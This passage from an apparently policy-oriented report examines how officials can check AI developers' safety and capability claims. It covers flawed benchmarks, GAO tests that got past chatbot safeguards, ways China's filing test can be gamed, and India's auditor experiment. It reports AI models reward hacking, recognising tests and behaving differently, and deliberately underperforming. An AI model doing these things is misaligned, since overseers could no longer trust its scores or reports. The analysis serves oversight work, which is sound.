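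The outside check also had problems. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and commissioned 300 of its problems, and Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the errors affected 42 percent of the problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so neither the 25 percent nor the 10 percent can be taken as the share of such problems that o3 could really solve.

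More recently, IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model for writing software, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published programs. The Decoder reports that an outside developer then found that the test environment had apparently been set up wrongly. Such errors can let a model find the answer without solving the problem. Nothing in the account suggests that the company caused the error deliberately.

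### What developers leave out

Omissions are harder to find than inflated scores because outsiders have no reported figure to check. Some developers disclose their omissions. OpenAI, for instance, said it ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties with the rest.

An official can calculate how much a disclosed omission could change a score. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 problems, or 70 percent. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 66.8 percent if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4 percent if it solved them all. A difference of that size could change a model's rank but not the general impression of its ability. Outsiders can do this calculation only because OpenAI reported the 477 along with the percentage.

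Sometimes a developer releases a model without publishing any report on its tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short document on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge it had made at an international summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The delay doesn't show that the tests had gone badly.

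An official would worry most about a bad result that a developer never mentions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. When outside evaluators get private access, the developer can usually influence the timing and scope of their work and whether they publish it. Arena's private tests show that developers do leave results unpublished, but outsiders mostly can't tell whether this happens with safety tests.

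None of these re-tests exposed an invented result, which is mildly reassuring about public benchmarks but weak evidence about anything else. A re-test can reveal an invented score only if the number is clearly wrong, so a developer that overstated how many trials it ran could still publish a figure that an outsider would reproduce. To rule out serious deception, auditors would need to inspect the company's internal records and systems in far more depth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for such audits, put the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

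### Safety figures and the GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested four of the most widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies that make them. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November.

With the help of experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four gave GAO's testers information that could have helped someone plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was sound. It adds that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots put together in hours what might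 have taken a person weeks or months.

In every test, the company's system refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got around it each time with well-known methods. The result supports the companies' claim to have safeguards, but also shows that a persistent user could defeat them.

GAO didn't compare its results with any figure that the companies had published. For example, OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported a score of 0.96 on requests for help with violent wrongdoing, meaning that the models avoided an unsafe answer 96 percent of the time. GAO tested newer models, so its work was not a re-test of this number.

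Both results could still be right, because a determined user can ask again. If the 4 percent failure rate applied independently to every attempt, the user would have an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts and an 87 percent chance after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. The company may also suspend the account before any attempt succeeds. Still, an average over a fixed list of requests doesn't measure what a patient attacker can get through repeated attempts. OpenAI separately tested attempts to get around the safeguards, and an official should ask for that figure too.

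The GAO tests can't provide a failure rate either. Four successes in four tests show that such attacks were possible on each platform, but not how often they would work or how much skill they need. The tests also can't be used to rank the companies, because each chatbot was tested in only one scenario. They did show that the weakness had practical consequences, but they didn't show that developers had made a false statement, since developers had already acknowledged to GAO in 2024 that their models might remain open to attack.

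An investigation by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gives a better idea of how often safeguards fail. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds planning violence and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten gave help, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time. The results varied widely even though all ten companies could have built stricter safeguards, which suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on the developer's choices. Again, the researchers had no matching figure from the developers to check.

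### Did developers follow their own frameworks?

Some disputes concern what a developer should have done about a figure that both sides accept. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards against harmful behavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI would have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

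OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the extra safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A re-test could not have settled the argument, because nobody disputed the rating. The disagreement was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI itself had written. A vague framework thus lets a developer choose the consequences of a result after seeing it, even if the developer measured honestly.

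Outside reviews of developers' risk reports have sometimes supported the developers' conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users' work, and judged that risk very low but not zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every argument for it. The review is useful confirmation of Anthropic's reasoning, but METR was mainly judging evidence that Anthropic had gathered, so a fault in the measurements could have misled them both.

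### How an honest figure can still be wrong

A developer can run every test it reports and publish every result, yet still give a government a figure that is far from the truth. The most common reason is weak elicitation. Epoch AI points out that evaluators make many choices at each stage of a test, any of which can affect the score, and most poor choices make the model look less capable than it is.

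Small shortfalls in how a model is tested can combine to hide much of its ability. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine aspects of a test, such as which tools the model can use and whether it may reason before answering. If the choice made for each aspect draws out 95 percent of the ability that the best choice would, and the effects multiply, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, of the model's full ability. At 90 percent each, it shows only 39 percent. They warn that real effects interact and can partly offset one another, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't estimate its size.

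Even one shortfall can matter when a score is near a threshold. The developer that reported 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology would have delayed the model's release if the score had been above 50. If its setup brought out only nine tenths of the model's ability, the full score would have been about 51. In that case nobody would have lied, and the evaluators may not have known that a better setup existed.

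Academic research won't necessarily reveal the error, because academics often test under weaker conditions than developers do. Gringras and Salahshoor examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing. Among the full texts on models that can reason before answering, only 21 percent disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. If university researchers get a lower danger score than the developer, that doesn't necessarily mean the developer overstated the danger.

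Safety evaluations are just as sensitive to their setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a widely used tool in which an AI auditor invents a situation and tries to provoke bad behavior from the model under test. Other AI models then grade the result from 1 to 10. One behavior they studied was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended trick to complete an impossible programming task.

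The researchers kept the tested models the same and changed only what they gave the auditor to read. When they supplied records of how the tested model had behaved on a similar benchmark, the reward-hacking score rose for every pair of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the benchmark, without the records, had much the same effect. When they supplied a real program to make the situation more lifelike, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The tool's scores for two other behaviors, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad idea, did not change consistently.

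Each of these averages came from about 20 runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between 1.7 and 6.1 is too large to be due to chance. A developer that tried several setups could report whichever score it liked best. A Petri score is therefore of little use to an official who doesn't know what the auditor model was given to read and how many setups the developer tried.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, causes a different kind of error. A language model may learn to recognize a safety test without anyone intending it. It may then behave better than it would with real users, which makes the safety score too high. It may also behave worse, for instance if it takes a staged emergency for fiction and plays along.

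Published measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, vary a great deal. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least part of its good behavior seems to have depended on suspecting a test. In a 2026 study with Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, Slater and colleagues found that the grading models mostly gave the lowest possible rating for evaluation awareness.

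These results do not show that awareness of being tested has declined, because they come from different models and different methods. Both also depend on what the model writes, so a model that recognized a test but didn't mention it would count as unaware. A low rate of such remarks is therefore weaker evidence of low awareness than it looks, especially if the developer has trained the model on conversations that contain none.

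A model could also do badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that a high score on a dangerous skill leads to restrictions. Auditors have had limited success finding deliberate underperformance.

Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. Few things raise it. A model can score above its real ability through luck, leaked answers or a faulty test, and evaluators know how to look for all of these. An official should therefore want more evidence for a reassuring result on a dangerous skill than for an alarming one, even when the developer has no reason to cheat.

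## A numerical safety target in use in China's filing system for generative AI

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under the national standard for these filings, at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be acceptable, so access to the Chinese market depends on reaching that score. The developers whose scores outsiders re-tested also wanted good results, but no government had told them what score to reach.

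The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard's preface names Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the drafting organizations, so some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped to write it.

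The standard is formally only a recommendation. Bit Wise explained a 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and expected the standard to become binding in practice because companies have to document their tests when they file.

### What the 90 percent measures

An answer counts as acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

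The list doesn't name biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to Bit Wise, an earlier technical document told developers to pay attention to such dangers, but the drafters of the standard dropped the reference. A model could therefore score 99 percent and still pose a catastrophic risk as defined in California's SB 53.

The company writes three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month and tests its model on random samples from them:

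| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard sets 2,000 questions as the minimum size of a company's own question bank, though press reports sometimes describe a government exam of that length. The 90 percent threshold is in the standard's main text, while the sample sizes and refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods.

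Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, told clients that provincial regulators often asked for more than these minimums. NetEase recommended a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions. It had a commercial reason to make the process sound demanding, but a company that expects a stricter regulator would be wise to exceed the published minimums.

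### How a company files

A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the procedure in six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include its blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It assesses its own model and sets up test accounts, some with its extra content moderation and some without.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
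5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model doesn't pass, the company changes the documents or the model in line with the office's feedback and submits them again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical evaluation. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to file again.

The self-reported score is only one part of the evidence. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* cites lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process and described it in the spring of 2024. They said a company might have to retrain its model several times before the CAC was satisfied. Some believed the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, and the lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded the documents. The government doesn't publish its test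 questions.

One of the lawyers pointed out that a company can't really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. The penalty for a bad result is therefore delay, which can hurt a company when competitors release new models every few months. This gives even an honest company a reason to aim for whatever score ends the process.

The delay may be getting shorter. In February 2026 Beijing's regulator announced that "one-on-one" guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had completed 216 filings, more than any other place in China. Guidance can help a company fix real faults, but a regulator that presents the number of filings as an achievement also gains when models pass, much as a governor under cadre evaluation gained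 from a city's high growth figures.

### Luck and repeated attempts

Suppose that 88 percent of a model's answers are acceptable across all the questions the company might ask. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, it will give 880 acceptable answers on average, and it needs 900. The typical variation from one sample to another is

√(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3 answers,

so the model has to do almost two standard deviations better than its average. It will manage this about 3 times in 100 (more exactly, 2.7). If the company draws ten fresh samples and reports the best one, the chance that at least one passes is

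1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰ ≈ 0.24,

or about 1 in 4. Nothing in the listed test methods requires a company to report how many samples it drew.

This calculation overstates the company's chance of passing, because the standard requires one sample judged by people and another judged by software. If the two samples are separate and both methods judge correctly, a model that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing both in a single attempt. Luck matters more in the refusal tests, which use smaller samples. A model that refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions, also two points below the required rate, has about a 1 in 10 chance of passing on a sample of 300.

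### Choosing easier questions

A company can gain much more by changing the questions. Suppose the same model answers acceptably on 80 percent of hard questions and 96 percent of easy ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 88 percent. If the company switches to 30 percent hard and 70 percent easy questions, the expected score rises to 91.2 percent, and the unchanged model has more than a nine-in-ten chance of passing a 1,000-question test on the first attempt.

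The rules don't prevent this. They require at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. In a bank of 2,000, the company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes. The rules for the banks don't specify how hard the questions must be.

The wording of test prompts can greatly affect a model's safety score. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax on 538 plainly worded Chinese prompts about harmful subjects. They then disguised the prompts in 21 ways, such as rearranging the text as an acrostic, to make another 8,877. The four models gave unsafe answers to between 0.93 and 3.35 percent of the plain prompts, but to between 11.68 and 30.05 percent of the disguised ones. If the pass mark were 90 percent safe answers,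 all four would pass on the plain prompts but fail on the disguised ones.

Yang and colleagues used their own safety policy rather than the 31 risks, so these percentages aren't scores on the state's test. The comparison is still relevant because, as Bit Wise noted of the draft, companies can pass the question tests without trying to trick their models. The final rules for the question banks don't call for disguised questions either.

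A company's score also depends on whether it counts refusals or harmful answers. On *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), an earlier Chinese benchmark, the best model refused 69.98 percent of the risky questions, but only 0.36 percent of its responses were rated harmful. With those questions as the must-refuse bank, that model would have fallen 25 points short of the 95 percent mark. A company that knows its model tends to answer such questions safely can put them in the general bank instead.

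An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If a company includes the minimum 50 questions on ethnic hatred in a bank of 2,000, a model that fails all of them loses only 2.5 percentage points. With 50 questions on each of three political risks, a model could fail all 150 and still score 92.5 percent by passing the rest. An official checking whether a model is safe on a particular subject should therefore ask for the score on each risk.

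### Training, filtering and grading to the test

One way the standard recommends making a model safer is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but the rules don't tell companies to use separate questions for training and for the results they report. A company that uses the same questions for both is teaching to the test, as the Texarkana contractors did.

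A company could also use its keyword filter to inflate its score. Companies maintain a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, and a company could add distinctive words from its own test questions. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that replaces bad answers shouldn't help a company reach 90 percent. But the company runs the test itself, and an outsider who saw only the final percentage couldn't tell whether it had switched the filter off.

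Lenient grading can also let a model pass when it should fail. Suppose 12 percent of a model's answers are unacceptable, but the grading software misses one in five of those. The model will pass with a score of 90.4 percent, when its true score is 88 percent. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on disguised prompts, and the judge that detected the most unsafe answers did not have the fewest false alarms. Acrostics made all seven worse at detecting unsafe answers. People also check the answers separately, which should catch some of these errors, but they usually work for the company. Bit Wise found that companies could hire an outside agency to run the tests, but almost none did in 2024.

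A company can also change its model after filing. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, so the timing of new tests may depend on the company's judgement. By then, the CAC's test results may be for a version that the public no longer uses.

### What makes the system harder to cheat

The state's own tests are the strongest protection. If a company has written itself easy questions, the regulator can ask harder ones. The regulator also receives the company's question bank, so it can see how easy the questions are and repeat some of them to check whether the reported score was plausible. It can also compare the accounts with and without extra moderation to find out how much the service depends on its filters.

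Repeated rounds weaken this protection, because a company learns something about the regulator's questions each time, though how much depends on the feedback. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a CAC team had audited the company at its office. The company failed the first time and didn't clearly understand why, so it asked other companies for advice. Passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting" and several months, according to the employee's account, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Vague feedback frustrates honest companies, but it makes the test harder to game than a list of failed questions would.

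The must-answer bank prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every question. Such a model would do very well in the first three tests, since a polite refusal contains nothing subversive or discriminatory, but it would also refuse every question in the must-answer bank, where the limit is 5 percent. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health. A company therefore has to make its model distinguish between forbidden and permitted questions on similar subjects, which is closer to what the regulator wants.

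This protection is incomplete because the company also writes the must-answer questions. A bank of 500 needs at least 20 questions on each subject, so a model could refuse every question about Chinese history and add only 4 percentage points to its refusal rate. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in which Chinese chatbots refused political questions, or answered them inaccurately, more often than foreign ones. That doesn't mean they broke the 5 percent limit, because the standard requires them to refuse some political questions.

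Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, to nearly the level of American models within months. This is probably a smaller problem for the filing tests than for tests of how a model behaves when it acts on its own, because a forbidden political question looks much the same whether a regulator or a user types it, and the model should refuse it in either case. Awareness could matter more if the state began to test for dangers such as deception.

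### Evidence of test preparation

Companies can now pay for help with the test. The Wall Street Journal found that the rules had given rise to specialized agencies that help companies train their chatbots to meet the state's censorship requirements. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* compares these agencies to test-preparation services.

Such an agency may teach a model to handle forbidden subjects consistently, which is what the regulator wants, or it may train the model on questions that tend to come up. The existence of these agencies therefore doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. An official could tell the difference by giving the model new questions on the same subjects. If it did much worse on them than on the familiar ones, the preparation had mainly improved its score rather than its handling of those subjects. No published study seems to have made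 this comparison for models that agencies prepared.

Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it from the regulator. This is one person's opinion about what is possible, not a documented case.

Outsiders can't tell from the public record how common any of these practices are, because the CAC announces only completed filings. For January and February 2026 it listed 48 new generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Outsiders don't know how many companies were still trying, how many attempts the successful ones had needed, or what those companies had scored. They therefore can't check whether scores bunch just above 90 percent, as Chinese cities' growth figures did just above their targets. The claim that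 companies have passed weak models by choosing easy questions or drawing repeated samples is an inference from the rules and the companies' motive. The accounts of months of adjustment and of preparation agencies come from journalists.

Tests by other Chinese bodies are of limited help. In July 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated research academy, graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine medium risk and four in lower categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These grades use a different scale, so they don't show whether the models would have reached 90 percent on the filing test. CAICT has also found serious risks in other tests, but it usually doesn't name the models.

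Companies publish few safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

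The count measures only what companies published, and a company that filed a public service should have given the CAC its test results even if it published nothing. Some of the 857 releases came before the generative AI rules of 2023, and others may never have become public services in China. But a foreign government or customer that wants to use one of these models usually can't see the results, so a filing number is little help in judging the model's safety.

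The state may eventually write more of the questions itself. Chinese authorities have begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models that also covers data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). If the CAC required companies to report scores on such a benchmark, companies could no longer choose easy questions, but the agencies that help them prepare would have a single test to study.

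## Choosing and paying the auditor

Companies that file a chatbot in China usually grade its answers themselves. In the United States, the Illinois law and the White House accord call for an outside auditor but let each developer choose and pay its own. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who honestly reports bad results may lose the client's next contract.

Suppose two firms offer to audit the developer that reported 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology, where a score above 50 would delay the release. One firm would rerun the test with better tools and might get 51. The other would check only that the developer had followed its written procedures. The developer can get a favorable report by hiring the second firm, without either firm lying. Auditor shopping means choosing an auditor for the report it is likely to give. It also puts pressure on honest auditors, since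 they can see which competitors get the work.

Four economists changed how factory auditors were chosen and paid in Gujarat, a state in western India, and the results are the best evidence on how much these arrangements matter.

### Audits for less than they cost

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an independent audit every year. Most of the factories discussed here hired private firms to do it. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

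The court had foreseen some of the risks. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plant managers all said the system produced unreliable information.

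Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the readings they reported. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). An auditor who took the measurements could hardly match the price of one who made them up. In a working paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting.

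### Four changes at once

With the regulator's help, the economists tried a different arrangement on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random for the new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
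- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Backchecks.** A backcheck is an unannounced repeat of a sample of an auditor's measurements by someone else. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, chosen at random, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
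- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

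### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 percent above it. In the backchecks, 19 percent of plants were in that range and 59 percent were above the limit.

The independent backcheck readings did not bunch, which ruled out the possibility that the plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. Without the backchecks, the bunching could have had that innocent explanation, as it could for Chinese growth figures. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, apparently because auditors who weren't going to measure anything found it easiest to write down a narrow pass.

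The pattern held across eight air and water pollutants. These percentages follow from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues for the last round of audits:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or four fifths, but did not end them. For soot and dust, auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14 percent there. The published paper estimates that the new rules removed nearly 70 percent of the average understatement, which is a safer figure to use than the working paper's description of the auditors' bias as essentially eliminated.

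Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old rules filed the most false reports for the pollutants that were most likely to bring their clients a penalty.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

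This is because the regulator was much more likely to punish large violations. It threatened to close a plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where the plant was less than 50 percent over. Honest audits changed the behavior of the plants most likely to be punished. The size of the effect is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

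### The same auditors under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second. They took assigned plants under the new rules and kept their own clients under the old ones. This overlap is a reason to doubt that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors.

Across all auditors, reports under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the difference was 18 points. Firms that passed their own clients reported violations at the plants assigned to them, in the same year and with the same certificate. If dishonest people had been the main problem, these firms should have falsified their reports under both systems. The higher fee also can't have made them honest just by making them richer, because they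 had that money whichever plant they visited.

The comparison treats each firm as a single unit, but some firms employed several teams and could have sent their more careful staff to the plants where they expected backchecks. The result is also less certain for the smaller set of readings that had a matching backcheck. In that set, the same firms again understated readings less under the new rules, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The evidence is still strong enough that an official who distrusts an audit should ask who chose the auditor before asking for a more reputable one.

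### Which change did the work

The economists introduced the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some backchecks. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and invent the readings, or pass part of the money back to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

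Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed roughly flat. Nobody randomized the bonus's timing, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed.

The evidence for backchecks is more tentative. Auditors working under the old rules were more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, presumably because they realized they could be checked again.

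The higher fee probably wasn't enough by itself to stop auditors from making up readings. Taking all the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. The average auditor could therefore have earned more by keeping the increase and making up the readings. The risk of exposure seems to explain better why so many didn't.

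The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and backcheckers might have started to collude if it had run longer. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

### More inspections, and the rules of 2015

Alongside the audit experiment, the same economists tested whether more frequent visits by the regulator's own inspectors would reduce pollution (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Plants in the extra-inspection group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to receive a citation, but their average pollution did not fall significantly.

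The main reason was that inspectors had already been using their judgement to find the worst polluters. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random and mostly turned up smaller violations that the regulator rarely punished severely. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by commissioning many more tests without aiming them at the most dangerous abilities, or without deciding what to do about a bad result.

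Gujarat kept at least part of the audit reform. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL, a research network that Duflo helped to found. The guidelines don't show that reporting stayed honest, because the experiment had combined random assignment with an adequate fee and regular backchecks.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrower usually pays for the rating, although investors once did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied the effect of this change in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's was already charging borrowers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until they no longer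 differed from Moody's. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

Like the audit firms in Gujarat, one rating agency gave different ratings when its source of income changed. The comparison wasn't randomized, but any other explanation has to account for why the ratings rose mainly where the agency had more to gain.

Duflo and colleagues summarize studies of more recent ratings, which suggest that the problem persisted. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia found that ratings paid for by borrowers differed more from those paid for by investors when the agency had more business at stake.

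The failure was very expensive. Between 2005 and 2007, Standard & Poor's gave its top rating to collateralized debt obligations (bundles of debts sold to investors), and 80 percent of those had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. The fee arrangement doesn't fully explain the failure, because the collapse of the American housing market also surprised many people who earned nothing from the ratings.

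The rating agencies were few, large and famous, which should have given them a strong reason to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but conclude from recent American history that these incentives aren't enough without oversight. There are also few AI evaluators.

### AI evaluators and their need for access

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could examine controls it helped design.

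Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Gujarat's experience supports the concern. Cheap auditors there had driven out careful ones even though the state certified auditors and limited repeat business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that the accord needs rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

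Some evaluators have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Under the letter's terms, each company would use several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

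These conditions deal mainly with ownership and money, but an evaluator also needs access. Even an evaluator that accepts no fee has little to publish unless the company lets it test the next model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's more detailed standard for leaving companies free to use future access to pressure evaluators. The paper also argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

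In Gujarat, by contrast, plants under the new rules had to admit the auditor they were assigned. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool would remove only part of the conflict of interest if governments let developers decide whom to admit.

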